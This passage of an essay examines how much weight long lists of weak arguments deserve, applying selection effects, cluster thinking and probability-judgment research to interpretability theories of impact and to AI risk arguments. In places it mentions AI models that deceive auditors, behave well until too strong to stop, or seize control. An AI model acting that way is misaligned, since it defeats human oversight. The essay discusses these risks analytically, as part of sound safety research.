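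The other objection was that a few arguments usually provide most of the support for a conclusion, and that keeping track of the rest introduces errors. Sinick thought four to eight weak arguments were manageable and often enough, but Nanda's list has more than twice that many entries.

### The investor in a bubble

Sinick's suspicion, offered without much prompting, is the most important concession: when a careful user of many weak arguments goes wrong, it is usually because one selection effect is driving all of them. A selection effect is a distortion caused by how the items we see were picked. Sinick gives the hypothetical example of a venture capitalist with four reasons to invest in a startup: its sector is growing, colleagues like it, its plan looks good and its founders are impressive.

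Now suppose the sector is growing because it is in a bubble. The colleagues like it because they have not noticed the bubble either. The plan looks good to someone who has absorbed the ideas behind the bubble, and the founders are impressive because everyone, including impressive people, is going into the sector. All four observations are still true, but the investor can no longer use them to tell a good investment from a bad one, because in a bubble both would show all four.

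Sinick's remedy is to look closely at how each argument would fail. The investor should treat the arguments as independent and invest if they would fail in different ways, but stay out if they would all fail in the same way. This is more useful than asking whether the arguments concern different subjects, since growth, colleagues, plans and founders are different subjects. But the investor has to think of the bubble, which the colleagues have failed to do.

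### Ten leaky buckets

Philosophers of religion had argued about the same thing decades earlier. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), Antony Flew objected to admitting that each traditional proof of God's existence fails and then presenting the failed proofs together as cumulative evidence. If one leaky bucket will not hold water, Flew wrote, "that is no reason to think that ten can". Alasdair MacIntyre had written in 1959 that three fallacious arguments are no better than one.

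Richard Swinburne quotes both remarks in *The Existence of God* (second edition, 2004) and answers that they seem to assume that only deductive arguments are any good. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. An argument that fails this test can still make its conclusion more probable. Suppose Smith had blood on both hands, stood to gain from Mrs Jones's death, and was near the scene at the time. Each fact alone hardly makes it probable that Smith murdered her, but together they may well do so.

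Even invalid deductive arguments can combine into a valid one. "All students have long hair" does not entail that Smith has long hair, and neither does "Smith is a student", but the two premises together do. Logic textbooks call such premises linked, because they support the conclusion only in combination. Convergent premises, such as separate clues about a murder, each give some support on their own.

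Another reply keeps Flew's buckets but puts them one inside another, so that water gets out only where the holes line up. Swinburne's reply in the second edition uses the murder clues and has no nested buckets, although people sometimes attribute this reply to him. Koffarnus (2026), writing for a Christian magazine, gives a version in which one aligns the buckets so that they cover each other's leaks. The image is useful because it also shows when stacking fails. If all the buckets came from a faulty mould and have a hole in the same place, a stack of ten holds no more water than a single bucket.

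Flew and Swinburne disagree less about how arguments add up than about what each argument is worth. In *Against Religion*, his 1966 review of Flew's book in The Spectator, Anthony Quinton accepted that ten invalid arguments are no better than one, but complained that Flew barely distinguished this from another true principle, that ten not wholly reliable witnesses are better than one. An argument that is worthless as evidence has an L of 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 ten times changes nothing. A witness who is right slightly more often than wrong has an L a little above 1, and ten such witnesses, if independent, can change the odds a great deal.

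So the strength of a long list depends on whether its items have any force, and adding more items cannot settle that. Sinick set a low bar for including an argument. After rejecting the physicist Roger Penrose's theory of consciousness on several fairly strong grounds, Sinick decided to give it some credence because great physicists are often right. Critics replied, fairly, that anyone could generate many weak arguments against Penrose too, and Sinick agreed that the evidence as a whole pointed against the theory. A low bar risks letting in arguments with no force, which then look like support because there are so many of them.

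Accepting weak arguments does more harm if they are accepted for one side only. Swinburne holds that we should act on a hypothesis to the extent that the total evidence makes it probable, so he counts the existence of evil as evidence against God, though of very limited force. In the example about degrees, adding three equally strong arguments against the claim to the three separate ones for it would bring the probability back to 50%.

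### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

GiveWell, Sinick's former employer, arrived at a similar view from its work comparing charities. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky credits Sinick among others and distinguishes two ways to reach a decision. Sequence thinking means using one model of the world to break the decision into questions, making a best guess on each, and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means considering the decision from several perspectives and weighing the recommendation from each by how much confidence that perspective deserves.

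Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for both, then reduces the estimates to account for doubts. Successive reductions of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% leave the space charity with one part in 8,000 of its initial estimate, but that estimate was so large that the charity still ranks higher. A cluster thinker makes the same calculation but treats it as one uncertain perspective among several. The vaccination charity seems better run, experts favour it and charities of its kind have a better record, so the cluster thinker prefers it.

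Cluster thinking differs in that it limits the weight an uncertain argument can have. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. Karnofsky favors this limit because a single missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. For example, the economist Robin Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death has ten steps, each with an estimated probability of 50% to 80%. If the correct figure for one step is 1 in 100,000, the conclusion no longer holds. Karnofsky also argues that successful forecasters combine several models without letting any one dominate.

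Karnofsky claims only that cluster thinking gives better decisions, not that it gives more accurate beliefs. Sequence thinking is better for discussion and for finding new ideas, because it makes assumptions visible. Cluster thinking is hard to write down and therefore hard to criticise. A cluster thinker can say "I see no problem with your reasoning" and still put little weight on it.

A long list of theories of impact is mostly a set of short sequences, as Rohin Shah's criticism of the auditing route showed, even though the list looks like cluster thinking. Karnofsky's perspectives can conflict, and some do not trace causes, such as the record of similar projects or the opinion of outside experts. Nanda's entries all favour interpretability. A cluster thinker would treat the whole list as one perspective, "people can describe ways in which this would help", and weigh it against what sceptical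 researchers think and how often similar research has proved useful.

Lists do correct one common fault in sequence thinking. At an effective altruism conference, an attendee kept hearing that some policy or technical win was worthless unless a second, harder thing also happened. The attendee responded by describing a future in which the harder thing doesn't happen and the win still matters a great deal. A critic correctly pointed out that a sequence thinker can add this causal path to the model. But people who work with one model tend to include too few paths, and so mistake a helpful condition for a necessary one. Writing out 19 routes makes that mistake less likely.

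### From arguments to routes

A cumulative case works when each argument has some force of its own, when the arguments come from separate sources and have separate flaws, and when the evidence against the conclusion is counted too. Separate sources are not always better. If we are unsure whether an instrument works at all, several consistent readings from it can make us trust it, and may be stronger evidence than one reading each from several doubtful instruments. But separate sources are the usual safeguard, and one critic of Sinick gave two good examples of arguments that lack them. A claim may have many studies behind it, all by the same four researchers, or a newcomer to nutrition may take a dozen arguments for low-carbohydrate diets from a single book. In either case, a reason to distrust the source weakens all the arguments that came from it.

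Separate flaws matter just as much for routes to a benefit. We can apply Sinick's test for the investor to Nanda's list unchanged, by asking how each route would fail and counting how often the answer is that the tools could not be trusted. It matters less that several entries come from Chris Olah. Their shared source doesn't make them more likely to fail together, because whether an audit catches a deceptive model doesn't depend on who first proposed the audit. The source does matter for our estimates, because if Olah was too hopeful about one route, Olah was probably too hopeful about the others, and such errors don't cancel out.

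Evidence against a claim also differs from the failure of a route to impact. A fact that counts against Smith's guilt lowers the probability of guilt however many clues remain, whereas a route that fails for reasons that don't affect the other routes removes only its own contribution. Contrary evidence corresponds instead to harm, such as the false reassurance that a faulty tool gives.

Routes can also be linked, like the two premises about Smith's hair. An audit may achieve little without a law behind it, and the law little without a reliable audit, so two routes that would fail separately might succeed together. This is the most convincing form of the nested-bucket reply. But two routes that need each other amount to one route, which fails if either part does, so a defender who uses this reply has to give up the claim that any one entry would be enough.

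One of Sinick's readers gave an example that concerns benefits rather than accumulating evidence. For years this reader had dismissed smartphones because no single application justified buying one. After talking with friends, the reader decided that a phone's many small uses were together worth a lot. Each application does a separate job, so the benefits add up, while the owner pays for the phone only once. Thirty uses worth $10 a year each make a phone worth $300 a year, even though no one would buy it for any one of them alone.

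An agenda that develops one ability with many uses is attractive for the same reason, and critics who demand a single decisive use are repeating the reader's earlier mistake. However, the reader was judging a phone that already worked. All thirty applications depend on the phone switching on, so if there were only a 10% chance that it ever would, its expected value would be $30 a year. The comparison also suits only the uses of interpretability whose benefits add up. Uses meant to prevent the same catastrophe are more like several alarm clocks set for the same hour, because only one needs to work.

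## Selection: what a list shows when its author was looking for reasons

A reader who cannot judge the routes on a list may still learn something from the fact that somebody managed to write it. How much depends on how likely the same list would have been if the agenda were worthless. Suppose the reader gives an agenda a 20% chance of being worth pursuing, and one of its supporters then publishes a long list of plausible routes. A committed supporter might manage this with 95% probability for a good agenda and 80% for a worthless one. The rule for combining evidence gives

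odds afterwards = (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.95 / 0.80) ≈ 0.30

which is a probability of about 23%. The list has moved the reader by three points.

A neutral assessor might produce the same list with 60% probability for a good agenda and 10% for a worthless one. The assessor's list would then multiply the odds that the agenda is good by 6, raising the probability from 20% to 60%. These figures are invented, but how much a list shifts the odds depends only on the ratio between its author's two probabilities. A supporter who can nearly always find something to write will have a ratio close to 1.

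It would be more informative if the supporter tried to explain how the agenda would help and failed than if they succeeded. Failure has a 5% probability for a good agenda and 20% for a worthless one, so it should lower the reader's estimate of the probability that the agenda is good from 20% to about 6%. A neutral assessor's failure would lower it only to 10%.

Readers often don't know which kind of author wrote a list. If the two kinds seem equally likely beforehand, the list raises the estimate to 30%, well short of the midpoint between 23% and 60%. Supporters produce lists much more often than neutral assessors do, so the existence of a list raises the chance that a supporter wrote it from 50% to 81%. Nanda falls between the two kinds of author.

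### The candidates nobody sees

A worthless agenda can yield 19 plausible routes to impact if enough candidates are considered. If one worthless candidate in ten looks plausible, someone who considers 190 will find 19 on average. Many people can also share the search. If 38 people each think of five uses for their work and mention only the ones that sound good, they have considered 190 candidates between them, and a compiler who accurately records what they say will list about 19. This is a selection effect like the one Sinick conceded could drive a whole set of arguments, and it occurs even if everyone involved is honest.

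A good agenda would need a shorter search. Suppose that a tenth of its candidates are sound and always look plausible, while a tenth of the rest look plausible without being sound. Then 19% of its candidates look plausible, compared with 10% for a worthless agenda. If N candidates gave 19 plausible routes, the odds that the agenda is good change by a factor of

L = 1.9¹⁹ × 0.9^(N − 19)

If the compiler considered 100 candidates, the result is about 39 times as likely for a good agenda as for a worthless one. If the compiler considered 190, it is about 340 times as likely for a worthless agenda as for a good one, even though the published list could be identical. Real candidates overlap, so the evidence would be weaker than these numbers suggest in both cases, but the number of rejected candidates clearly matters, and a compiler could easily record it.

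Searching for objections can partly correct for this selection. An agenda's supporters usually outnumber its critics, so a newcomer will hear more reasons for it than against it. But if there are only a few serious objections, a small group of sceptics will eventually find most of them, so the imbalance matters less in an old debate than in a new one. The list of routes to impact can keep growing, though, because there is no obvious limit to the number of uses people can imagine for an ability nobody has yet.

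### Writing the conclusion first

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes the extreme case of a biased search. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and various signs, such as a blue stamp or a shiny surface, are imperfect evidence of which. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet and fills the space above with every sign that favours B, leaving out the rest. A curious inquirer writes down all the signs for both boxes and then works out a probability of 85% that the diamond is in box B. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's estimate but not the arguer's conclusion, which depended only on who paid more.

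Yudkowsky adds that nothing the arguer writes above the bottom line can make the conclusion any more or less correct. That is true, but the reader can still learn from the signs, provided they know how many there were. Suppose there are 20 independent signs, and each points to the right box 60% of the time. The arguer lists the 12 that favour box B. A reader who takes the list at face value multiplies the odds by 1.5 twelve times and concludes that B is about 130 times as likely as A. A reader who knows that the other eight signs favour A cancels them against eight of the twelve and gets 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1 in favour of B. If the arguer had found only eight signs for B, every item on the sheet would still point to B, but the odds would be about 5 to 1 in favour of A.

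Someone reading a list of theories of impact can't make this correction, because nobody knows how many signs there were. They also can't easily tell which kind of author wrote it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested checking the author's past accuracy, whether the author had an incentive to be biased, and, through spot checks, whether the evidence is a fair sample. The commenter also pointed out that most people are neither clever arguers nor curious inquirers. They start with an estimate of 65, say, meet evidence that points to 45, and settle on 55. After several rounds, much of the original bias may be gone.

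Yudkowsky meant the essay as a caution for one's own thinking and warned against using it to dismiss other people's conclusions, since anyone can call an opponent a clever arguer. In the essay's example, a driver hears the brakes squeal, dislikes the cost of replacing them, and looks for reasons why the car might be fine. The driver is really following the rule "Never repair anything expensive", so their safety depends on how good that rule is. A researcher could ask whether the rule behind a list of 19 routes is "keep doing the work I enjoy". That may be a good rule for someone with good taste in problems, but then the argument for the work should be about their taste.

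### The many arguments for AI safety

The field of AI safety has had this argument about its own importance. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, describes coming away from a conference struck by how varied people's reasons were. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, counted at least six, each of which one could believe without believing the others:

- A superintelligent system that pursues slightly wrong goals as hard as it can will seize control.
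- Even if we knew exactly what goals to give such a system, we would not know how to make it adopt them.
- AI systems may come to run the economy and make decisions too complex for people to correct.
- No human being or institution is safe with absolute power over the long term, so an AI that faithfully carries out human wishes could still lead to disaster.
- People could misuse AI to build weapons, attack infrastructure or make a dictatorship permanent.
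- The effects of AI will be so large that it is worth finding out how to steer them.

Ngo accepted that more arguments usually make a conclusion more likely, but thought their quality mattered much more than their quantity, because "it's easy to make up weak arguments". He even saw a large number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality, since a field that keeps its conclusions while its reasons change shows a warning sign of motivated thinking, especially when people consider those conclusions socially important.

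Ngo also gave a counterexample, credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have worried that someone would use them deliberately, that they would go off by accident, that they would start a much larger chain reaction than expected, or that they would destabilise politics. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have been as divided in its reasons as AI safety is now, and its overall concern would have been right. One of Ngo's readers suggested that such cases arise when a good outcome requires several things to go right, because different people will worry about different ones.

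The example shows that a sound concern can easily have many arguments behind it, which suggests that the probability of a long list given a sound concern is high. It doesn't show how often people produce equally long lists for concerns that turn out to be unfounded. To estimate that, we would need to look at technologies that worried people for four different reasons and then did no harm.

Whether the field's reasons had really changed is partly a question of fact. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compares later arguments with Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book focused on alignment, assumed that AI would improve in a sudden jump, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. According to Adamczewski, the argument relied heavily on the jump to explain why a single system could gain decisive power, why people could not solve alignment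 by trial and error, and why a system might behave well until it was too strong to stop.

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later dropped the assumption of a sudden jump and kept the focus on alignment, arguing that human values could lose their influence even if progress was gradual. Others pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. None of these arguments depends crucially on a jump, but their proponents had set them out in less detail than Bostrom had set out his, and the last three risks are rarely existential in scale. The factual conclusion changed along with the reasons, while the practical conclusion that AI deserves priority stayed the same. A weaker forecast can still justify that priority, but only if the original case was stronger than it needed to be.

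Wei Dai, who had taken part in the early discussions, objected to Ngo's warning. Dai said that many of the supposedly new arguments had been present from the start, but nobody had written them up as clearly or emphasised them as much. For example, early proposals had tried to deal with the danger of trusting human values as they are, and people had wanted a single AI project to lead partly because they feared the effects of competition between several. Ngo replied that the warning concerned the field as a whole, and reworded it to say so. The changes in argument would count against the field if they came from newcomers who rejected the old arguments and found new ones, or from people changing their minds, but not if they were only a change of emphasis.

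Other readers suggested more innocent explanations. One reply to Adamczewski was that some people were already worried about misuse in 2010, and the community had since grown to include them. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* attributes part of the apparent shift to confusing fast progress with sudden jumps. These explanations would account for only part of the apparent shift, because some people who had accepted the old argument did come to doubt it.

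Dai then asked how much change a sound field should show. Even an important field will have some newcomers who disagree and some members who change their minds, so Dai thought change was evidence against a field only if it exceeded what one would expect of an important one. Ngo answered that anyone who finds more change than they had thought there was should become a little less confident, whatever amount they consider normal.

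A simple model shows what Dai and Ngo each got right. Suppose a sound field changes its main arguments twice a decade on average, an unsound field does so four times, and the changes come at random. Then k changes in a decade multiply the odds that the field is sound by e²/2ᵏ. One change multiplies them by 3.7, two by 1.8, three by 0.9 and four by 0.5. As Dai thought, a moderate amount of change isn't a bad sign, and two changes are evidence that the field is sound. But the break-even point is just under three changes, between the averages for sound and unsound fields. Ngo's point also holds. Someone who began at even odds and believed there had been one change would be 79% confident that the field is sound. If they then learned there had been four, their confidence should drop to 32%.

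### Reasons that replace one another

David Moss, replying to Ngo, distinguished two situations that can look alike. In one, people believe something because of x, x turns out to be weak, and they switch to citing y. In the other, several considerations support the conclusion at the same time. Moss thought Ngo's list was an example of the second, which didn't surprise him because a powerful agent would normally be dangerous in more than one way.

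The first situation is the stronger warning because we see a reason fail while the conclusion stays exactly as firm, which shows that the conclusion did not depend on that reason. Suppose that when their main reason fails, people who follow the evidence keep their conclusion at full strength half the time, because they have other reasons, while people who started from the conclusion always keep it. One such episode doubles the odds that the conclusion came first, and three in a row multiply them by eight. Someone who presents 19 routes on the same day has not yet been tested in this way.

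Each failure is also evidence against the next reason. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a short record, gives the next case a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Before any reason has been tested, the estimate is 1 in 2. After three reasons from the same people have seemed sound and failed, it is 1 in 5 for the fourth, even if the fourth sounds just as good. A list that appears all at once has no such record until readers start checking its entries.

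Replacing one argument with another is sometimes harmless. Moss gave the example of someone who first thinks the main problem is to describe precisely what we value, and later thinks it is to make a machine pursue what we describe. This person now understands the same worry better. The old and new arguments may also share a core, such as the thought that we could not stop systems more powerful than ourselves from doing things we don't want. If that core convinced people, they should lose only some of their confidence when they give up one detailed version of the argument.

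In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, but still considered AI safety and governance high-priority areas of research. Keeping a conclusion after dropping a reason for it can look like a search for reasons, but Garfinkel spent the longest part of a public interview explaining what was wrong with the best-known argument for that priority, which a committed advocate would be unlikely to do. *Varieties of Doom* makes a harsher charge about the debate in general. It describes doom as several interlocking layers and claims that people who stop believing in one move their anxiety to another. If so, refuting any single scenario would change few people's minds.

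Dates help to tell the cases apart. A reason that somebody wrote down before the earlier one failed can't have been invented to replace it, which is why Dai's history matters. That history does less to explain why people began to emphasise the reason only afterwards. To explain that, we would need to know what they would have said earlier if asked what remained of their case without its main argument. Supporters of a research agenda can answer this in advance by writing down how much less they would value the agenda if each route failed.

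### Suspicious convergence

A list can be suspicious even if none of its reasons has failed. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis (2016) imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. Lewis calls this suspicious because the best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even when the two standards usually agree. For example, fast runners tend to throw further than slow ones, but the best sprinter is not the best discus thrower.

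Lewis gives two reasons why the best option by one standard is unlikely to be the best by another. First, there are often trade-offs at the top, as when elite athletes train for one event at the expense of others. Second, only one option is best for the arts, but many others are nearly as good, and by chance one of those will probably do better on whatever else matters for welfare. Agreement between two standards is less surprising if there are few options, if the standards are very closely related, or if a few options are far better than the rest.

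The suspicion applies much more to claims that something is best than to claims that it is good. Lewis would doubt someone who says a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. It is much more believable that the diet is best for animals and generally better for the environment and health. Similarly, replacing coal with gas helps both the climate and air quality, but a policy chosen only for clean air might start by cutting the sulphur in diesel, which would do little for the climate.

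Nanda's list is on the safer side of this distinction, since Nanda claims only that interpretability could be useful in 19 ways. The suspicious step is to conclude that interpretability is the best choice for auditing, for persuading regulators and for changing the habits of the field. Each of those aims has its own specialists, whose methods will often serve it better. Lewis notices that arguments of this kind tend to stop early. An advocate of some cause learns that the far future matters most, replies that the cause has some benefits for the far future and that working on the far future directly is very speculative, and stops there. But the cause's own effects on the far future are speculative too, and the advocate never compares the two.

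The essay also suggests a test that researchers could apply to their own projects. If they would favor the same projects whichever theory of impact they used, the theories are probably not guiding the work. For example, if animal charities matter mainly for their effect on the far future, the best charity for that purpose is probably not the one that does most for animals today. Yet people who adopt this justification usually keep recommending the same charities. Similarly, if interpretability is valuable mainly for catching deceptive models, that should change which models researchers study and which results they count as progress.

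### Does it matter where a route came from?

The obvious objection is that this argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of its content. A route is a claim about cause and effect, and its author's motives don't affect whether it works. Lewis grants that Oliver may be both biased and right.

But the origin of an argument still affects how much we should rely on somebody's word. Lewis gives the example of someone who is unsure whether God exists and hears the case from a Christian apologist. Even if they find each argument persuasive, the apologist has probably chosen the arguments to favour one side, so they should discount their overall impression. The discount applies to the assumption that the arguments are a fair sample, and does not make any of them false.

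The size of the discount should depend on whether we can check a route ourselves. If we can, the result replaces the author's word, and the author's motives no longer matter. One commenter on *The Bottom Line* observed that a clever arguer can't sabotage a proof that a machine verifies. The claim that interpretability helps researchers find bugs in today's models is also fairly easy to check, because one can give the tools to some researchers and not to others and compare the results. Nobody can yet test the claim that an audit will catch a future model that is trying to deceive its auditors. We have to rely partly on the judgement of the people who make that claim, so it matters how they came to believe it.

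If someone has tested an entry on a list, a reader can therefore ignore where it came from. But the reader should discount untested entries more heavily the more their author wanted them to be true. This is awkward for interpretability, because nobody can test most of the routes to impact with the largest claimed benefits.

In a recent debate on the theory of deep learning, the method behind modern AI models, one reviewer judged a list first by its origin and then by its contents. A 2026 paper argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and pointed to five growing bodies of work. *Quick Paper Review* called the paper less a neutral assessment of the evidence than a manifesto for one research agenda. That judgment was about the list's origin, and it was reasonable for readers who would not study the five bodies of work themselves. A few days later, after talking to colleagues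 and going through many of the technical papers, the same reviewer published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which found parts of the work much more interesting than expected. The reviewer could now assess the work without relying on the paper, which was as much a manifesto as before.

Insiders can reasonably answer the charge of bias by saying that they know more. Opera lovers, for example, may see benefits in opera that outsiders miss. Lewis proposes several ways to tell knowledge from attachment. If insiders have been unusually good at predicting how opinion in related areas would change, they probably know something. If people who discovered opera before the arguments about welfare rate its welfare benefits much higher than people who learned the arguments first, the order in which they learned things partly explains their ratings. One could run the same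 comparison on AI researchers by asking those who joined interpretability before they cared about safety, and those who joined because of safety, to rate the same 19 routes.

### Lists for other agendas

The model at the start of this section used an assumed 80% chance that a supporter could write a long list for a worthless agenda. Published lists for other agendas provide only a rough check on that figure, because nobody publishes a list for an agenda they consider worthless.

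Apollo Research, which was founded to audit AI systems, published *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* in 2023. The paper gives three ways in which auditing in general could help, nine more for auditors from outside the company that built the system, and separate accounts for five types of audit. Some of the first twelve are specific to auditing. For example, an outside auditor can compare the safety culture of several companies, which a company's own staff can't do. Others would fit almost any safety organisation, such as using profits to pay for research, which any company with the same priorities could do, and lobbying for good regulation, which any independent organisation could do. Two of the nine, on sharing expertise and on sharing information, end with nearly the same claim, that publicising common safety problems will discourage companies from racing each other.

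The list for the science of deep learning, which studies how neural networks learn, is long for another reason. Several of its routes to impact, including auditing and changes to training, come directly from the lists for interpretability. Others are benefits that would apply to any respectable academic subject, such as easier collaboration with universities, more publications, better academic careers and a way to interest academics in safety. These benefits are openly described as secondary and not what should decide the choice of agenda. The list also includes several reasons against the work, such as slow progress and the number of people already doing it.

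So it seems fairly easy to write a dozen entries for an agenda one likes, and some of them will be generic or borrowed. Generic benefits are real, but they don't help anyone choose between agendas, because rival agendas have them too. Borrowed benefits can also be counted more than once. For example, catching a deceptive model before its release appears as a benefit of interpretability, of the science of deep learning and of auditing. Apollo Research even names progress in interpretability among the assumptions its plans depend on. If all three agendas contribute to catching the same model, a funder who adds up the value of the three lists will count that success three times.

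In its auditing list, Apollo Research also sets out eight limits of auditing and eight assumptions, and concedes that auditing may not be a good use of people's time if the assumptions are wrong. A pure search for reasons would be less likely to produce these admissions. As an auditor, Apollo Research predictably suggests remedies for most of the limits, but some of the assumptions are definite enough for events to prove them wrong. One is that regulators will require action when an audit finds something alarming. Much of the list depends on this assumption, and Apollo Research writes that without such a requirement "there is not much point in doing audits". *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 case for outside audits, still includes stronger incentives for companies to adopt them among the four things its plan requires, along with high standards, a rapid increase in the number of auditors, and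 better technical methods.

A list is also more informative if it states objections next to the reasons. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes selected counterarguments with its entries. One entry argues that highly competent AI systems with bad goals would come to control the future. One counterargument is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so its supporters need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. A list of theories of impact could similarly include, for each entry, the other agendas it would support equally well.

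## Psychological studies: how people produce and judge lists of reasons

The arithmetic for long lists requires someone to choose the routes and estimate a probability for each. Psychologists have studied both tasks since the 1970s, mostly with students and on problems far removed from AI, such as working out why a car won't start or filling a vacancy for police chief.

### Judging how likely something is

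A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree for a car that fails to start. Its seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 such failures and divided them among the branches. Students who saw the full tree put about 8% in "all other problems". Other students saw a tree with three branches missing, so the cases from those branches belonged in "all other problems" too. Judging by the first group's answers, they should have put about 47% there, but they put 14%. Experienced garage mechanics did better, but their figure was still only about half what it should have been.

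The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, whereas adding detail to the tree made little difference. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* lists auditing as three entries. If people judge routes the way they judge branches, auditing will seem more important to someone who reads three short entries than to someone who reads the same content in one long entry.

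However, the people with the short tree made the clear mistake in this experiment, giving too little weight to causes they couldn't see. Someone who has never read a list of uses for interpretability may undervalue it in the same way, and the list would then correct the error. So longer lists raise people's estimates, but this doesn't show which estimate was nearer the truth.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Someone who judges a hypothesis H against an alternative A compares the support for each, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind:

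judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

According to the theory, spelling out H as "H₁ or H₂ or H₃" can raise s(H) but never lower it. Doing so may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the others more vivid. If the support is 6 for H and 4 for A, the judged probability of H is 60%. If spelling out H raises its support to 9, the probability becomes 69%, even though H still describes the same event. In one experiment, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%.

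One claim is that people's separate estimates for the parts add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Another is that people give a higher answer to a single question if it mentions some of the parts. The evidence for the first claim is much better. In their review of the field, *Inside and outside probability judgment*, Lagnado and Sloman accept the first claim and reject the second as a general rule.

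The effect also appears in medicine. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, a 2007 survey, respondents read three case descriptions and judged how likely various diagnoses were. Some saw two named diagnoses and "other", while the rest saw a longer list that split "other" into several diagnoses. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total was higher in both versions. In all three cases, the excess was larger with the long list. A reader who rates 19 routes separately and adds up the results should expect a similar excess, and overestimating each entry slightly is enough to distort the total badly.

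Evidence for the weaker claim has been mixed from the start. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) predicted the effect of mentioning parts in three problems and found it in two. In one of those two, people thought "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than "not a guilty verdict", probably because many had forgotten that juries can fail to agree.

*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) tested the claim on 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One question described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets". Others saw a version with a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across all the questions, the average answer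 was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example and 44.6% with an untypical one. The three versions of each question describe the same event, yet mentioning an unlikely way for it to happen lowered its average judged probability by more than 11 points.

Two other groups studied the examples for a memory test before they answered the plain question. Their averages were 55.1% and 55.0%, so having horses in mind did not lower the estimate unless the question named them. The researchers concluded that people normally judge a category by its typical members, and that naming an atypical member makes them judge that one too.

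In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) also found that naming typical examples had no effect on probability estimates, while naming atypical ones lowered them. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". Later experiments found similar effects on estimates of spending and of how long a task would take. An atypical example can also raise an estimate if it is more likely than the examples it displaces, so the effect depends on how probable the named example seems.

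Suppose we ask one group how likely interpretability is to reduce the risk from AI, and another how likely it is to do so "through microscope AI or in some other way". Even Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to be competitive, so these results suggest that the second group would give a lower answer, although both questions cover the same possibilities.

Varied examples can also make a category seem more likely than similar examples do. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, reports a series of experiments with 1,115 participants. The researchers asked, for example, how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". They had matched the cities for how typical and how likely they were. In one experiment with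 131 people, estimates were about 5 percentage points higher when the examples were varied. The difference was about the same in a larger, preregistered experiment with 494 people. The researchers had expected varied examples to work by bringing more of the category to mind, but their measures of what people recalled didn't explain the effect. Nanda's list ranges from training methods to regulation and the habits of researchers, so it may seem more promising than an equally long list of ways to audit a model.

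### Starting points and missing steps

People who know very little about a question often start by giving every possibility an equal chance. Depending on the wording, they may put the chance that next Sunday will be the hottest day of the week at one in two, because it either will be or won't, or at one in seven, because there are seven days. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025) repeated the 2003 experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich that had found this effect, using a plan that a journal had accepted before the data came in. In the first study, the effect appeared clearly for a question about the weather, in only some of the tests for one about sport, and not at all for one about business. Where the effect occurs, it is a risk for anyone who rates routes one at a time, because "Will this route work or not?" suggests a starting point of 50%, which is far too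 high if the true chance is half a percent.

But ignorance doesn't always push estimates up. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked some people how probable it was that the freezing point of alcohol is below that of petrol, and others how probable the reverse was. Few people know any evidence for either answer, and the average estimates for the two possibilities added up to less than 100%. Most people are also unfamiliar with the ways interpretability might reduce risk, so we can't assume that a reader will overrate every entry in a list of them.

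Lagnado and Sloman also write that when a prediction depends on an uncertain first step, people tend to treat the most likely outcome of that step as certain. In their example, you plan to bet on Water Boy, a horse that runs well in the rain. You see dark clouds, decide that it will probably rain, and then estimate the horse's chances as if it definitely will. A correct estimate would also account for the chance that it stays dry. When routes share a bottleneck, people can make the same mistake on every entry of the list. A supporter who thinks interpretability tools will probably work might ask what an audit would achieve and leave out the chance that nobody can carry one out.

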